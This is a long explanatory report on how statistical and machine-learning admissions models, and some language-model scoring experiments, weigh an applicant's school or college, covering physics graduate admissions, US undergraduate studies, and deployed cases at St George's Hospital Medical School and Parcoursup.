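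Posselt's account also implies that a college's reputation may change how much a committee values an applicant's grades. If a committee trusts high grades more when they come from a well-known college, reputation helps applicants with high grades most. A model that only adds up separate weights for grades and selectivity would fit such a committee badly, because it treats reputation as a fixed bonus. GRADE's designers allowed for this by letting their model combine reputation with grades.

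*Metrics First, Diversity Later* tested part of this account with numbers. Posselt and colleagues used logistic regression to predict who made each program's short list and then who got an offer. Higher physics GRE scores helped at both stages. With grades and all the test scores held equal, an extra 100 points on the physics GRE multiplied the odds of making the short list by about 1.8. (The test's scale runs from 200 to 990.)

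Women's odds of making the short list were 1.9 times those of men with the same grades. When Posselt and colleagues also held test scores equal, the figure rose to 3.2. They conclude that the committees valued gender diversity but that reliance on the test held women back. All six programs had joined a project to increase diversity, so they may not be typical. Omitted-variable bias would favour women in a sex-blind model trained on these decisions. The model would probably put less weight on the physics GRE than the committees did, because women tend to score lower on the test but were more likely to be short-listed than men with the same grades and scores.

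The study can't show whether attending a selective college helped applicants, because Posselt and colleagues collected the name of each applicant's college but left it out of their models. If reputation did help, the models' estimates for grades and test scores may include some of its effect. Posselt and colleagues refer to a 1997 analysis of five fields by Attiyeh and Attiyeh for a statistical estimate of the college's role. In that analysis, attending a selective college was one of the three strongest predictors of admission.

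### A department where selectivity seemed not to matter

Young and Caballero got a different result at their Midwestern physics program, which admitted 48 percent of its 512 domestic applicants between 2014 and 2017. They used a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. They trained it on 70 percent of the files, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 30 times with different random splits.

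The forest predicted 75.8 percent of decisions correctly, both with all 14 features and with only undergraduate grades and the physics GRE score. A rule that rejects everyone would be correct 52.3 percent of the time. Admission had a rough threshold at a physics GRE score of about 700, though very high grades could partly make up for a lower score. All seven features of the applicant's college and its physics department ranked below grades, three of the four GRE scores and the applicant's research area.

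Young and Caballero identified "meaningful" features by ranking them by how much each one contributed to the forest's predictions, removing the least helpful and retraining. They kept the smallest set of features that predicted about as well as the best. A feature can fail this test and still affect some decisions. If a college's reputation had decided five of the 512 cases, a model without it would still have predicted about half of them correctly by chance. Its accuracy would have fallen by only about half a percentage point, which is less than the standard error of 0.6 points. The procedure could also miss a larger effect, because the 358 files used for training include few pairs of applicants who are nearly tied.

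Young and Caballero make a similar point. Citing Posselt, they suggest that committees may use the college to choose between applicants with similar grades and scores. They also had no data on letters, essays or research experience. If a committee trusted letters from famous departments, it would have favoured applicants from those departments for a reason missing from the model's data. That preference should still have shown up in the features describing the college, but it evidently wasn't strong enough to.

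Young, Verboncoeur and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the same period in *Rubric-based holistic review represents a change from traditional graduate admissions approaches*, and the result held. Across 125 combinations of settings for the forest, no feature of the college ranked above seventh. A large, separate bonus for selective colleges is therefore unlikely in this department, but selectivity could still have influenced admission through the test score.

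### How selectivity can act through a test score

Mikkelsen and colleagues studied this first step using 2,575 domestic applications from 2017 and 2018 to four public universities and one private one. They modeled whether an applicant reached a given physics GRE score, not whether the applicant was admitted, and repeated the analysis for 19 cut-offs between 620 and 800. They cite a survey in which 32 percent of physics graduate programs said they filtered applicants by a minimum score, and several others used a rough cut-off. *The Physics GRE does not help applicants “stand out”* (2020) explains that such a filter appeals to faculty because they review applications on top of their teaching and research, and may not have time to read every letter and essay.

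The table gives odds ratios from their logistic regressions. An odds ratio of 2 means that a feature doubles the odds of reaching the cut-off when the other features stay the same.

| Feature | Cut-off 650 | Cut-off 710 | Cut-off 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades one standard deviation higher (about B to B+) | 2.53 | 2.63 | 2.87 |
| "Most competitive" college (Barron's) | 3.40 | 2.79 | 1.62* |
| "Highly competitive" college (Barron's) | 1.98 | 1.55* | 1.22* |
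| Large undergraduate physics program | 1.96 | 1.74 | 1.94 |
| Private college | 0.96* | 1.42* | 2.07 |
| Minority-serving institution | 1.17* | 1.05* | 1.13* |
| Female applicant | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

(An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant. The comparison for both Barron's categories is with all less competitive colleges.)

Attending a "most competitive" college raised an applicant's odds of reaching 710, near the cut-off that departments most often use, about as much as moving from a B to a B+. An applicant who would otherwise have had an even chance of reaching 710 had a 74 percent chance. The advantage shrank at higher cut-offs, where private colleges and large doctoral programs mattered more.

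Suppose a department admits 75 percent of applicants who score at least 710 and 20 percent of those who score lower, without considering where they went to college. If 74 percent of applicants from selective colleges reach the cut-off, compared with 50 percent of other applicants, the department will admit about 61 percent of applicants from selective colleges and 47.5 percent of the others.

A model that receives both the score and the college will give the college no weight, because the college makes no difference among applicants on the same side of the cut-off. Removing the college from the model therefore changes nothing. But applicants from selective colleges still have an admission advantage of about 13 percentage points, which the model reproduces through the test score. If 60 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B attended selective colleges, as in the earlier population, the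 department admits about 55 percent of A and 50 percent of B.

Statisticians call the test score a mediator, because the effect of the college passes through it. If a developer removed the score from the model but kept the college, all 13 points would move to the college's weight. Young and Caballero found that the college adds nothing to a model that already has grades and the physics GRE. We would expect that result in a department like the invented one, but also in a department where selectivity had no influence at all. Only a study of where the scores come from can distinguish the two, and the results from Mikkelsen and colleagues favour the first.

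Whether the advantage is fair depends on what the test measures. Students at selective colleges may have learned more physics, in which case the score reflects real knowledge and the gap reflects unequal prior opportunity. Young and Caballero cite research in which the highest scorers were only 7 percent more likely to complete a PhD than the lowest. But PhD completion can be observed only for admitted students, a problem known as selective labels. This tends to make a test look less useful than it is, because students admitted with low scores presumably had excellent applications otherwise.

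### What the null results for race and minority-serving colleges mean

Attending a minority-serving institution had no significant effect in the logistic regressions at any cut-off, but the estimates were imprecise. At the 710 cut-off, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.60 to 1.82, so the data are compatible with odds anywhere from 40 percent lower to 82 percent higher. The models also controlled for the college's selectivity and the size of its physics program. If minority-serving colleges tend to be less selective or to have smaller physics departments, the models would attribute any resulting disadvantage to those features rather than to minority-serving status.

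The weak results for race are also hard to interpret. Mikkelsen and colleagues had so few Black, Latino, Native American and multiracial applicants that they combined them into one category. The combined scores looked much like those of white applicants, although the separate groups differed. The category was significant at only a few cut-offs. The researchers think combining the groups hid real differences. They also suspect that people who expected to score badly never applied.

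By contrast, sex had a clear effect. A man's odds of reaching the cut-off were nearly six times those of a woman with the same grades and the same kind of college. The test score is therefore a much better proxy for sex than the college is in a physics model.

Mikkelsen and colleagues also ran a random forest on the same applications, with a different result for selectivity. The model reached an AUC of about 0.9 using only grades, sex and the number of PhD graduates from the applicant's department, and removing the Barron's selectivity rating did not reduce its performance. Selective colleges often have large physics departments, so the rating and the number of PhD graduates carry much of the same information, and a forest can predict well with only one of them.

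The logistic regressions show signs of the same overlap. Mikkelsen and colleagues had two years of graduate numbers for each department and ran the models once with the higher number and once with the lower. When they switched to the lower number, the odds ratio for a large undergraduate program at the 710 cut-off fell from 1.74 to 1.28 and was no longer significant, while the odds ratio for a most competitive college rose from 2.79 to 3.09. The applicants and their scores were the same in both runs, so a small change in how the researchers measured department size had shifted part of the estimated association from program size to college selectivity.

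### What changed when the department adopted a rubric

Young and Caballero had studied a department at Michigan State University. Starting with applicants for fall 2018, its faculty rated each applicant low, medium or high on 18 criteria. Young, Tollefson and colleagues (2021) report in *Rubric-based holistic review* that academic preparation, research and personal qualities such as perseverance each counted for 25 percent of the total, fit with the program for 15 percent, and the general and physics GRE together for 10 percent. Representatives of each research area then chose whom to admit, using the total as a guide.

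To see whether a college's prestige affects professors' opinions of an applicant, the researchers compared the ratings of 321 domestic applicants from more and less selective colleges, counting the top two Barron's categories as selective. The ratings differed significantly only on the two GRE criteria. They did not differ significantly on the subjective criteria, such as quality of research or initiative, where one would expect applicants from selective colleges to get higher marks if prestige influenced reviewers. The result was the same when the researchers also counted large state universities such as Michigan State as selective.

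This is good evidence against a strong halo effect in one department, but 321 applicants are too few to rule out a small one, especially after a correction for testing 18 criteria. The evidence also covers only ratings, because the researchers did not check whether the department admitted applicants from selective colleges more often than others with the same ratings. The reviewers had just attended a workshop on fair admissions and had to justify each mark against written definitions, so they may have behaved differently from the committees Posselt observed.

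Young, Verboncoeur and colleagues then compared models of the department's decisions before and after the change.

| | Before, application data | After, application data | After, rubric ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic applicants | 512 | 511 | 321 |
| Admitted | 48% | 34% | 43% |
| Model's accuracy | 75.6% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy of rejecting everyone | 52.7% | 66.0% | 55.3% |

(The last column leaves out applications that were too incomplete for faculty to rate.)

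Before the rubric, the model avoided nearly half of the errors that rejecting everyone would produce. Afterwards it avoided about a sixth, or about a quarter when given the faculty's own ratings. The researchers conclude that the admissions process had probably changed, and that there may now be several routes to an offer.

Their AUC result is weaker evidence for this than the drop in accuracy. They call the later model poor partly because its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.7 they consider acceptable. But in the earlier data, the AUC matches the accuracy almost exactly (0.756 and 75.6 percent in one test, 0.754 and 75.4 percent in another). The two would match in an evenly split pool if the AUC were calculated from yes-or-no predictions, which ignore how applicants rank within each predicted group. Young and Caballero had reported an AUC of 0.82 for the same applicants. The later figure of 0.63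 may therefore understate how well the model could rank people.

The researchers also found that a model trained on the earlier decisions did worse on the later ones than a rule that rejects everyone. The department's admission rate had fallen from 48 percent to 34 percent in the meantime, so a model trained on the earlier years would predict too many admissions even if the committee still valued the same things.

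Features of the college stayed near the bottom of the ranking after the change, and the physics GRE stayed at the top even though it now counted for only 5 percent of an applicant's total. This may be because faculty used all three levels for test scores but seldom gave anyone a low mark for research or personal qualities. A criterion on which nearly everyone does well can't separate applicants much, however large its official weight. Young, Verboncoeur and colleagues warn against relying on these rankings, since a random forest will rank its features even when it predicts badly.

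Young and colleagues (2023) report that after the department adopted the rubric, the share of women among those admitted rose from 13 to 31 percent, and the share of underrepresented minorities from 9 to 12 percent. The study had no comparison department, so other changes in those years may have contributed. The racial figures are harder to assess because the university's application system didn't collect race during the rubric's first three years.

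The department has since dropped the GRE from its rubric, which removed the only way selectivity visibly helped applicants to Michigan State. By 2023, only about a quarter of physics and astronomy programs in the United States and Canada still required or recommended the test. Without GRE scores, an applicant's college may matter less, but committees could also start to rely on its reputation instead.

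Data from Posselt and colleagues offer weak evidence of such substitution. In the one program of their six that didn't require the physics GRE, a one-point rise in grade average multiplied the odds of admission by 20. In the other five, the figure was 6.2 at most, and in three of them grades had no significant effect on offers. The program without the test had only 139 applications, so its estimate is very uncertain. If its committee also read grades in light of the reputation of the applicant's college, as the professors in Posselt's book did, then dropping the test would have made the college more important.

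## What do models trained on real application files show?

Selective American colleges receive more applications than their staff can read with equal care, so they must choose which to read first. One college used to sort its undergraduate applications into three pools, mainly by SAT or ACT score, and start with the top pool. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, tested whether a model trained on the college's past decisions could sort applications better.

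The researchers used 13,248 applications from the 2019–20 cycle and set aside 2,650 for testing. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. The model received 1,434 columns from the Common Application, a form that about a thousand American colleges share. These covered grades, activities, honors, optional subject tests and the type of high school. The researchers left out SAT and ACT scores, applicants' names and addresses, and the names of their high schools.

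The institution had put 1,509 of the test applicants in its top pool, so the researchers put the 1,509 with the highest predicted chances in the model's top pool. Then they retrained the model without sensitive attributes such as race, sex, family income, parents' education, religion, citizenship and region.

| | All applicants | SAT-based top pool | Model's top pool, with sensitive attributes | Model's top pool, without them | Admitted |
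|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 14.6% | 8.7% | 22.9% | 14.6% | 26.9% |
| Women | 29.2% | 28.6% | 40.0% | 31.5% | 45.3% |
| Legacy | 3.0% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| Share of admitted applicants found in the pool | – | 82.5% | 91.9% | 87.1% | – |

(URM stands for underrepresented minority, which on the Common Application means Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Legacy applicants are relatives of alumni.)

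### A preference that mostly failed to leak

The figures imply that the institution admitted about 21 percent of URM applicants and 10 percent of the others. Those rates alone don't prove unequal treatment, because URM applicants might have had stronger files. But the model predicted decisions better when it had the sensitive attributes along with the rest of the file, so at least some of those attributes were linked to admission among applicants with otherwise similar files. Selective colleges said openly at the time that they considered race, which was still legal.

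The past decisions therefore favoured URM applicants, but a model blind to the sensitive attributes showed very little sign of having picked up that preference through other features. It placed 57 percent of URM applicants in the top pool, the same as for applicants in general, compared with about 89 percent when the model had those attributes.

Legacy applicants did much better, with about 95 percent of them placed in the top pool by both versions of the model, because legacy status was not among the attributes removed. Blinding the model therefore removed an advantage for minority applicants but left the legacy advantage, which mainly helps rich applicants at Ivy-Plus colleges.

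The even split for URM applicants doesn't prove that no preference leaked through. A blind model's scores also reflect real or apparent differences in the rest of the file, and the SAT-based pool suggests that URM applicants had lower test scores. If they were also behind on other academic measures, a small leaked preference could have offset that gap. The researchers also removed several likely proxies for race, such as income and region, along with race itself, so the result doesn't show what happens when a college withholds race alone.

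The study also does not isolate the effect of selectivity. Both versions of the model included the type of high school, but neither included its name, which could be one of the best clues to race in a segregated school system. A model that included school names might retain far more of the old preference.

If past decisions had penalized all URM applicants about equally, the blind model would also have dropped most of that penalty, because the proxies are so weak.

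### What essays and letters add

That model did not include essays or recommendation letters. Lee, Thymes and colleagues (2023) added them in *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing*, using 14,915 applications to a selective university in 2022–23, the last cycle before the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions. They removed only 13 features describing race and sex, and examined the 10% of test applicants whom each model ranked highest.

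| Model | AUC | URM share of top tenth | Women's share | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With race and sex, no text | 0.884 | 64.2% | 46.8% | 29.1% |
| Without them, no text | 0.809 | 16.1% | 45.8% | 19.1% |
| Without them, personal essay | 0.804 | 16.7% | 41.8% | 18.4% |
| Without them, university's own essay questions | 0.829 | 20.7% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| Without them, teachers' letters | 0.796 | 14.7% | 57.5% | 16.1% |
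| Without them, all of these texts | 0.821 | 21.4% | 48.1% | 18.7% |

The URM share drops from 64 to 16 percent, a much larger drop than in the earlier study, partly because the top pool is smaller. In the earlier study, the top pool held 57 percent of applicants, so a group that made up 14.6 percent of applicants could fill at most about 26 percent of it.

All the texts together recovered about 5 of the lost 48 points, and even that gain was not statistically significant. The university's own questions did more than the personal essay, probably because one of them invited applicants to write about their identity. (The Justice Department objected to prompts of this kind at UCLA's law school.)

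Letters, however, raised the share of women in the top tenth to 57.5 percent, well above the share when the model's data included each applicant's sex. The researchers presume that pronouns in the letters revealed applicants' sex. The letters also made the predictions slightly less accurate. Deleting the column for sex doesn't make a model sex-blind if the letters it uses still contain words like "she" and "her".

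Earlier work by Alvero and colleagues gave good reason to expect leakage through essays. In 2020 they found that even simple language-processing models could distinguish between essays by applicants of different incomes and sexes, according to *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024). A 2021 study by Alvero and others of 60,000 applications found that essay content and style were closely linked to household income and SAT scores.

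These findings are consistent with the small effect of essays in the table. An essay can reveal that an applicant is poor, but that clue helps a model predict past decisions only if income affected them and the rest of the file doesn't reveal it. The Common Application already includes parents' education and whether the applicant qualifies for a fee waiver. Alvero's results also concern income and sex, whereas the large loss in the table is by race.

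The results also depend on how the text is represented. Lee, Thymes and colleagues reduced each text to single-word counts and a mixture of 20 topics, which loses most of what a human reader would notice. They suggest that a large language model could represent an applicant's identity and experience better. If so, it would probably leak more of that information.

Abbadi, Himeur and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Augmented and Fair Machine Learning Framework for University Admission Prediction*, got modest gains from adding GPT-4 ratings of personal statements to a model based on more than 2,000 student records. But they simulated the ratings, so the result doesn't show what information a language model would extract from real essays.

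### Removing race, class or choice of major

Both studies trained and tested their models on files from a single year. Lee, Harvey and colleagues used 59,833 applications from four years at an engineering-focused university. They trained on the first three years and tested on the 15,540 applications from 2022–23, which is closer to how a college would use a model. Their top pool was the highest-ranked fifth.

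| Features removed | URM share of top fifth | Low-income share | First-generation share | Admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| Intended major | 52% | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| 12 features describing race | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| 29 features applicants can't control | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |

(First-generation applicants are the first in their families to attend college.)

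URM applicants made up 16 percent of all applicants and 51 percent of those admitted. Removing only the 12 features that describe race lowered their share of the top fifth to 20 percent, so about a tenth of their overrepresentation remained. The 29 features in the last row are these 12 and 17 others, including sex, citizenship, family education, income and type of school. Removing all 29 eliminated the remaining overrepresentation.

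Some of the 17 features may therefore have been weak proxies for race. School type could be one, but so could income and family education, and the researchers didn't remove any of them separately. The features may also have affected admissions independently of race, if the university favoured poorer applicants of every race.

Low-income applicants made up 32 percent of the pool but only half that share of the top fifth as ranked by the model without data on their circumstances. The remaining features, such as test scores and activities, evidently put them behind. A model with that data could learn that the university judged the same record more generously when it came from a poorer applicant. Removing the data made the model pass on more of the effects of unequal prior opportunity.

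Removing race from the model changed the academic strength of the top fifth only slightly. Among those who submitted scores, the average test-score percentile rose from 97.0 to 97.8, or roughly from 1480 to 1490 on the SAT.

The table also shows how the choice of label affects what a model can learn. The models were trained to predict admission, but the researchers judged them partly by how many admitted or waitlisted applicants they found, reasoning that waitlisted students also met the university's requirements. URM applicants were 51 percent of those admitted but only 21 percent of those admitted or waitlisted. A model trained to count both outcomes as success would therefore have far less of the preference to learn, even from the same committee's decisions in the same years.

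### A thousand models from the same files

Lee, Harvey and colleagues also measured how far an applicant's place depends on chance. They trained 1,000 versions of the model, each on a bootstrap sample, which is a random draw from the training files in which some files appear more than once and others not at all. For each applicant they calculated

*self-consistency* = 1 − 2 × *M*₀ × *M*₁ / (*M* × (*M* − 1))

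where *M* is the number of models, *M*₁ the number that put the applicant in the top fifth, and *M*₀ the number that didn't. This is the chance that two models picked at random agree about the applicant. If 975 of 1,000 models agree, it is about 0.95, which the researchers took as the threshold for a consistent result.

Only 9 percent of applicants were consistently in the top fifth, and 60 percent were consistently outside it. The other 31 percent moved in and out depending on which files the model was trained on. More than half of any one model's top fifth were therefore applicants whom an equally good model might have left out.

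When the models did not use race, the share consistently in the top fifth fell to 5 percent. Arbitrariness rose by 39 percent on the researchers' overall measure. It increased for Asian, white, Hispanic and multiracial applicants but fell slightly for Black applicants, because the models more consistently left them out of the top fifth.

These numbers are a reason to be wary of any claim about how one feature affected one person. If an applicant drops out of the top pool when a developer retrains the model without school type, the cause may be the missing feature or chance differences in the new sample. Averages over many applicants and many retrained models vary much less, so the drop from 53 to 20 percent is convincing even though most individual placements aren't.

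### Direct admission by grades and test scores

Van Busum and Fang (2024), in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, studied direct admission to the School of Science at a large urban university, a much simpler process than a committee's review of essays, race and family background. Until 2020, applicants needed a grade average of at least 3.0 and a test score of at least 1080. The university then made test scores optional, and applicants who withheld them needed a 3.3 average and good results in high-school mathematics.

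The dataset covers about 19,500 applicants from 2017 to 2023. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which separates predicted admissions from predicted rejections with a single flat boundary. Its features included grades, race, sex, first-generation status and state residency, but nothing about the applicant's school. The table shows average error rates over 500 random splits of the data. One model covers the 11,600 applicants who had to submit scores, and the other covers all applicants but does not use scores.

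| Group | Wrongly rejected, with scores | Wrongly admitted, with scores | Wrongly rejected, no scores | Wrongly admitted, no scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.9% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 37.4% |
| Non-white | 13.5% | 11.3% | 16.5% | 28.4% |
| Not first-generation | 8.4% | 17.7% | 9.5% | 34.2% |
| First-generation | 14.8% | 10.7% | 19.4% | 29.0% |
| Men | 8.8% | 18.4% | 11.2% | 28.9% |
| Women | 10.4% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 34.5% |

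("Wrongly" means contrary to the school's actual decision.)

The model made errors that favoured white applicants and those whose parents had attended college, even though the school applied the same rule to everyone. Van Busum and Fang say this is not evidence that the school's decisions were biased. The errors may arise partly because the model has a flat boundary, which can't follow the corner in a rule that requires two minimums. The model must therefore misclassify some applicants near the corner, and groups with different grades and scores will fall on different sides of it.

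The model without scores was trained mostly on decisions that had depended on test scores, so it inferred the missing scores from the other data. Sex and first-generation status became its most important features after grades. Group membership stood in for test scores, which reverses the usual worry that a school or postcode will stand in for group membership. The share of first-generation applicants wrongly rejected rose from about 15 percent to 19 percent.

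The same thing can happen when a college goes test-optional and a developer deletes the test scores from its older files. If the model's inputs included the selectivity of an applicant's earlier institution, the model would then shift some of the scores' weight to it, as in the earlier physics example.

### Closing an income gap at Irvine

Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tried to remove class differences from a model instead of just measuring them. They used two sets of applications to study computer science at the University of California, Irvine, one of 4,442 files from 2021 and the other of 26,243 files from 2018 to 2024. Each file had about 140 features, including information about the high school and answers to essay questions. The label was the human readers' score for the file, reduced to high or low.

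Their method, adversarial debiasing, sets two networks against each other. One predicts the readers' score, and the other (the adversary) tries to work out from that prediction whether the applicant has a low income. The first network minimises

*prediction loss* − *λ* × *adversary's loss*

so it gains when the adversary fails. The number *λ* sets how much that matters compared with accuracy. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague raise it automatically during training while the two groups' results remain far apart. Both networks are Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection where an ordinary network learns a single weight.

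The measure of success was the lower group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the higher group's. On the smaller dataset, this ratio rose after debiasing from 21–32 percent to 86–90 percent for income, and from 19–27 percent to 90–93 percent for first-generation status.

The results for the larger dataset are harder to trust. For the best model on that dataset, the paper reports a ratio of 99.25 percent for income and a gap of 3.2 percentage points between the groups. A ratio that high limits the gap to 0.75 points, so at least one figure must be wrong if both describe the same predictions.

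Closing the gap also reduces accuracy, as measured against the readers' scores. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague cite a proof that when a model gives two groups equal rates of favourable predictions, its average error is at least half the difference between their actual rates. If readers gave high scores to 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, the error would be at least 10 percent. Whether that error is a real loss depends on whether the readers judged poorer applicants' preparation correctly or marked them down unfairly.

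The method can't distinguish between these cases because the adversary receives only the final prediction. It also doesn't show which of the 140 features account for the gap, so the high-school information may account for most of it or none.

### When a decision depends on who else applied

All of these models score each applicant separately, but a college with a fixed number of places can't decide that way. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) show in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* that this limits how well any such model can predict. They describe an admissions rule by its "instability", the number of existing decisions that can change when one more person applies, and its "variability", the number of different admitted applicants whom a newcomer might displace.

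A school that takes the students with the highest grades has a variability of 1, because any strong newcomer displaces the same borderline student. A school that fills half its places by English scores and half by mathematics scores has a variability of 2. Dong and colleagues prove that no model with a fixed cut-off can reproduce a rule with limited places. A model that ranks applicants and takes the top of the list can do so only if the school's rule also ranks everyone on a single scale.

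Researchers tested this on 199 New York City high-school programs, using applications from 2021 and 2022. Most programs publish their admission rules, so the researchers could simulate each program's decisions for any set of applicants. They trained models on the 2021 decisions, then gradually replaced the 2021 applicants with those from 2022. When places were unlimited, accuracy hardly changed. When places were limited, accuracy fell, even for the 2021 applicants used in training, because the new competitors changed which of them would be admitted. It fell further for programs that filled their places from several separate lists.

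A similar effect could produce a misleading weight on an applicant's school. Suppose a university never takes more than three people from one high school. Ten strong students apply from a very selective school, and the university rejects seven. A model trained on that year's decisions learns that applicants from this school have a 30 percent chance. The next year only three apply, and the university would take them all, but the model still gives each of them a 30 percent chance. The low score looks like prejudice against the school, but it comes from the three-person limit and the number of students who applied the year before.

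Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims also recognised that applicants compete for places, and recommended showing admissions officers only groups of applicants, not any individual's predicted chance of admission. Their model's average predictions for each tenth of the applicants closely matched the actual admission rates. The model is therefore a reasonable way to organise the reading of applications, but a poor basis for telling a particular applicant that she was rejected because of her school.

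### What language models do with the name of a school

None of the five American studies of undergraduate files isolates the effect of school selectivity. Lee, Harvey and colleagues came closest when they removed school type from their model, but they removed 28 other features at the same time, and school type is not the same as selectivity. The studies of physics applicants included Barron's selectivity ratings, but they concern graduate admission.

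Researchers have varied an applicant's school in experiments with large language models. If a college asks a language model to judge a file without giving it the college's past decisions, the model can't have inherited the committee's bias. Any preference it has comes from the text and feedback its developers used to train it. If a college trains a language model on its own past ratings, as Virginia Tech did for essays, the model could have both the committee's bias and preferences from the developers' training.

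In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) prompted four small open models to act as admissions officers at 60 real colleges. The researchers invented 30,000 applicants with realistic links between income, grades and test scores, and asked the models for a one-word decision on each. Three models gave usable answers, but the fourth, Llama 3.1, rejected nearly everyone.

The type of high school made little difference. With grades, scores and activities held roughly equal, coming from a public school multiplied an applicant's odds of admission by between 0.82 and 0.97, which at worst lowers a 50 percent chance to 45 percent. Being a first-generation applicant multiplied the odds by 1.9 to 10.3, and qualifying for a fee waiver by 1.6 to 4.2. Real Ivy-Plus colleges, by contrast, admitted private-school applicants at twice the rate of comparable public-school applicants.

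These preferences changed when Nghiem and colleagues also asked the models for a short justification. The figure for public schools then ranged from 0.72 to 1.12, and Llama began admitting applicants. About 11 percent of the justifications mentioned school type, and 67 percent mentioned first-generation status. The profiles listed only whether a school was public or private, so the experiment can't show how a famous school name would affect the models' decisions.

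*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* tests the effect of names by asking four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to score candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios. Six of the scenarios concerned graduate admission, and the others covered hiring, loans, research grants and public policy. The candidates had the same credentials and differed only in name and university.

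Candidates from MIT scored 0.30 points higher on average than otherwise identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Changing the name from Anglo to Latino or Arabic had no significant effect. An audit that varied only names would therefore have missed the advantage these models gave MIT candidates.

MIT and Guayaquil differ in country as well as prestige, so a second experiment used two universities in the United States and two in Latin America, with one prestigious university in each pair. Prestige added 0.19 points and a location in the United States added 0.13. In the graduate admission scenarios alone, prestige added 0.16 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.34. That result isn't statistically significant, but the estimate for hiring was the same size and was significant. Six admission scenarios are probably too few to detect an effect of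 this size.

The prestige bonus of a sixth of a point is small next to the effect of publishing in *Nature* instead of an obscure journal, which added nearly two points in a third experiment. It is larger relative to the spread of scores for any one kind of candidate, which had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. A small, steady bonus would decide many places in a ranked list of applicants with similar records. The models in this experiment and Nghiem's are small or dated by late 2026, so stronger ones may behave differently.

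It is also unclear whether such a bonus is a fault. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that language models similarly penalize less prestigious institutions when reviewing scientific manuscripts. It calls this bias because the manuscript stayed the same and the affiliation gave no information about it. A reviewer can judge the whole manuscript, but an admissions reader hasn't seen the courses behind a grade average, so the college's name may be evidence of preparation.

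## What happened when deployed systems scored people by their school?

Apart from GRADE, nearly all the models described so far were built for research and were not used to make decisions about real applicants. Regulators, courts and journalists have examined a few systems that did affect people, in admissions, exam grading, lending and hiring. In most of these systems, people's school or college counted for or against them, usually because someone had decided it should.

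### A program that copied a selection panel

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to choose which of its roughly 2,000 annual applicants to interview. Dr Franglen, a staff member, wrote it to reduce the selectors' work and, he hoped, their inconsistencies, according to a BMJ editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database. He adjusted the program until its grades resembled the selectors'. Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* reports that the school adopted it only after it showed a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the old procedure.

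The program discriminated by race and sex, not by school. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program classed people as Caucasian or not by their surname and place of birth, and marked down those it classed as non-Caucasian. The Commission for Racial Equality found that a non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points. Being a woman worsened it by about three. By the editorial's estimate, up to 60 applicants a year, about 3 percent of the total, missed an interview because of their race or sex.

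Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program in December 1986. St George's replied that it had not known the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised this when the program came up for review. The commission found the school guilty of systematic racial discrimination, and the school scrapped the program. Collier (2020) recalls that most colleagues ostracised him and that he was told he had lost any chance of a professorship.

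The 90 to 95 percent match should have worried people more than it reassured them, because a program can match a prejudiced panel that closely only by copying most of its prejudice. But Franglen had given his program what amounted to a column for race, built from names and birthplaces, which anyone who read the code could have found. The case is therefore different from proxy leakage in a group-blind model.

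### Parcoursup and the applicant's lycée

French pupils apply to higher education through Parcoursup, a national platform that more than 812,000 people used in 2018, its first year. Each course ranks its own applicants, and its committee may use software, which critics call "local algorithms", to produce a first ranking. A national algorithm then handles the offers. A senator, the head of a local council and a group of unions and associations complained to the Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman, that some courses automatically favoured applicants from prestigious lycées (upper secondary schools).

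The minister for higher education replied that the ministry's own ranking tool could not take an applicant's lycée into account. She knew of one university, in Paris, that had included it in its own tool, to avoid penalising applicants from certain Paris lycées with a reputation for severe marking. The Défenseur des droits (2019) also learned that committees at a Paris university had given a fixed bonus to applicants from every lycée in Paris. The university called this a misunderstanding. Each oversubscribed course has a cap on applicants from outside its area, and the committees had wrongly thought they had to enforce it.

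Adjusting for how strictly a lycée marks has little in common with giving a bonus to all Paris lycées, which doesn't correct for any difference in marking. If a lycée marks the same work two points lower (out of 20) than others do, adding two points to its pupils' marks makes them comparable with everyone else's. A university could check this correction against results in the national baccalaureate exams.

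Nobody measured how many applicants either practice affected. The Défenseur asked eight Paris institutions how they chose applicants, and half didn't answer. The closest figures are for Créteil, the education district east and south-east of Paris. In 2018, the number of Créteil pupils who received at least one offer of a place in Paris rose by 65 percent, but the number who accepted one fell by 0.4 percent. Rents and train journeys could explain why acceptances didn't rise with offers just as well as local algorithms could.

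The Défenseur's legal argument treats the lycée as a proxy for where an applicant lives. French law forbids discrimination in education by place of residence, and most pupils in general and technological education have to attend the lycée in their catchment area, so an applicant's lycée largely depends on where they live. Favouring or marking down applicants by lycée can therefore amount to discrimination if it excludes people because of where their school is. The decision adds that a course may never use the lycée, even as a minor criterion, to reject applicants from schools it considers less prestigious.

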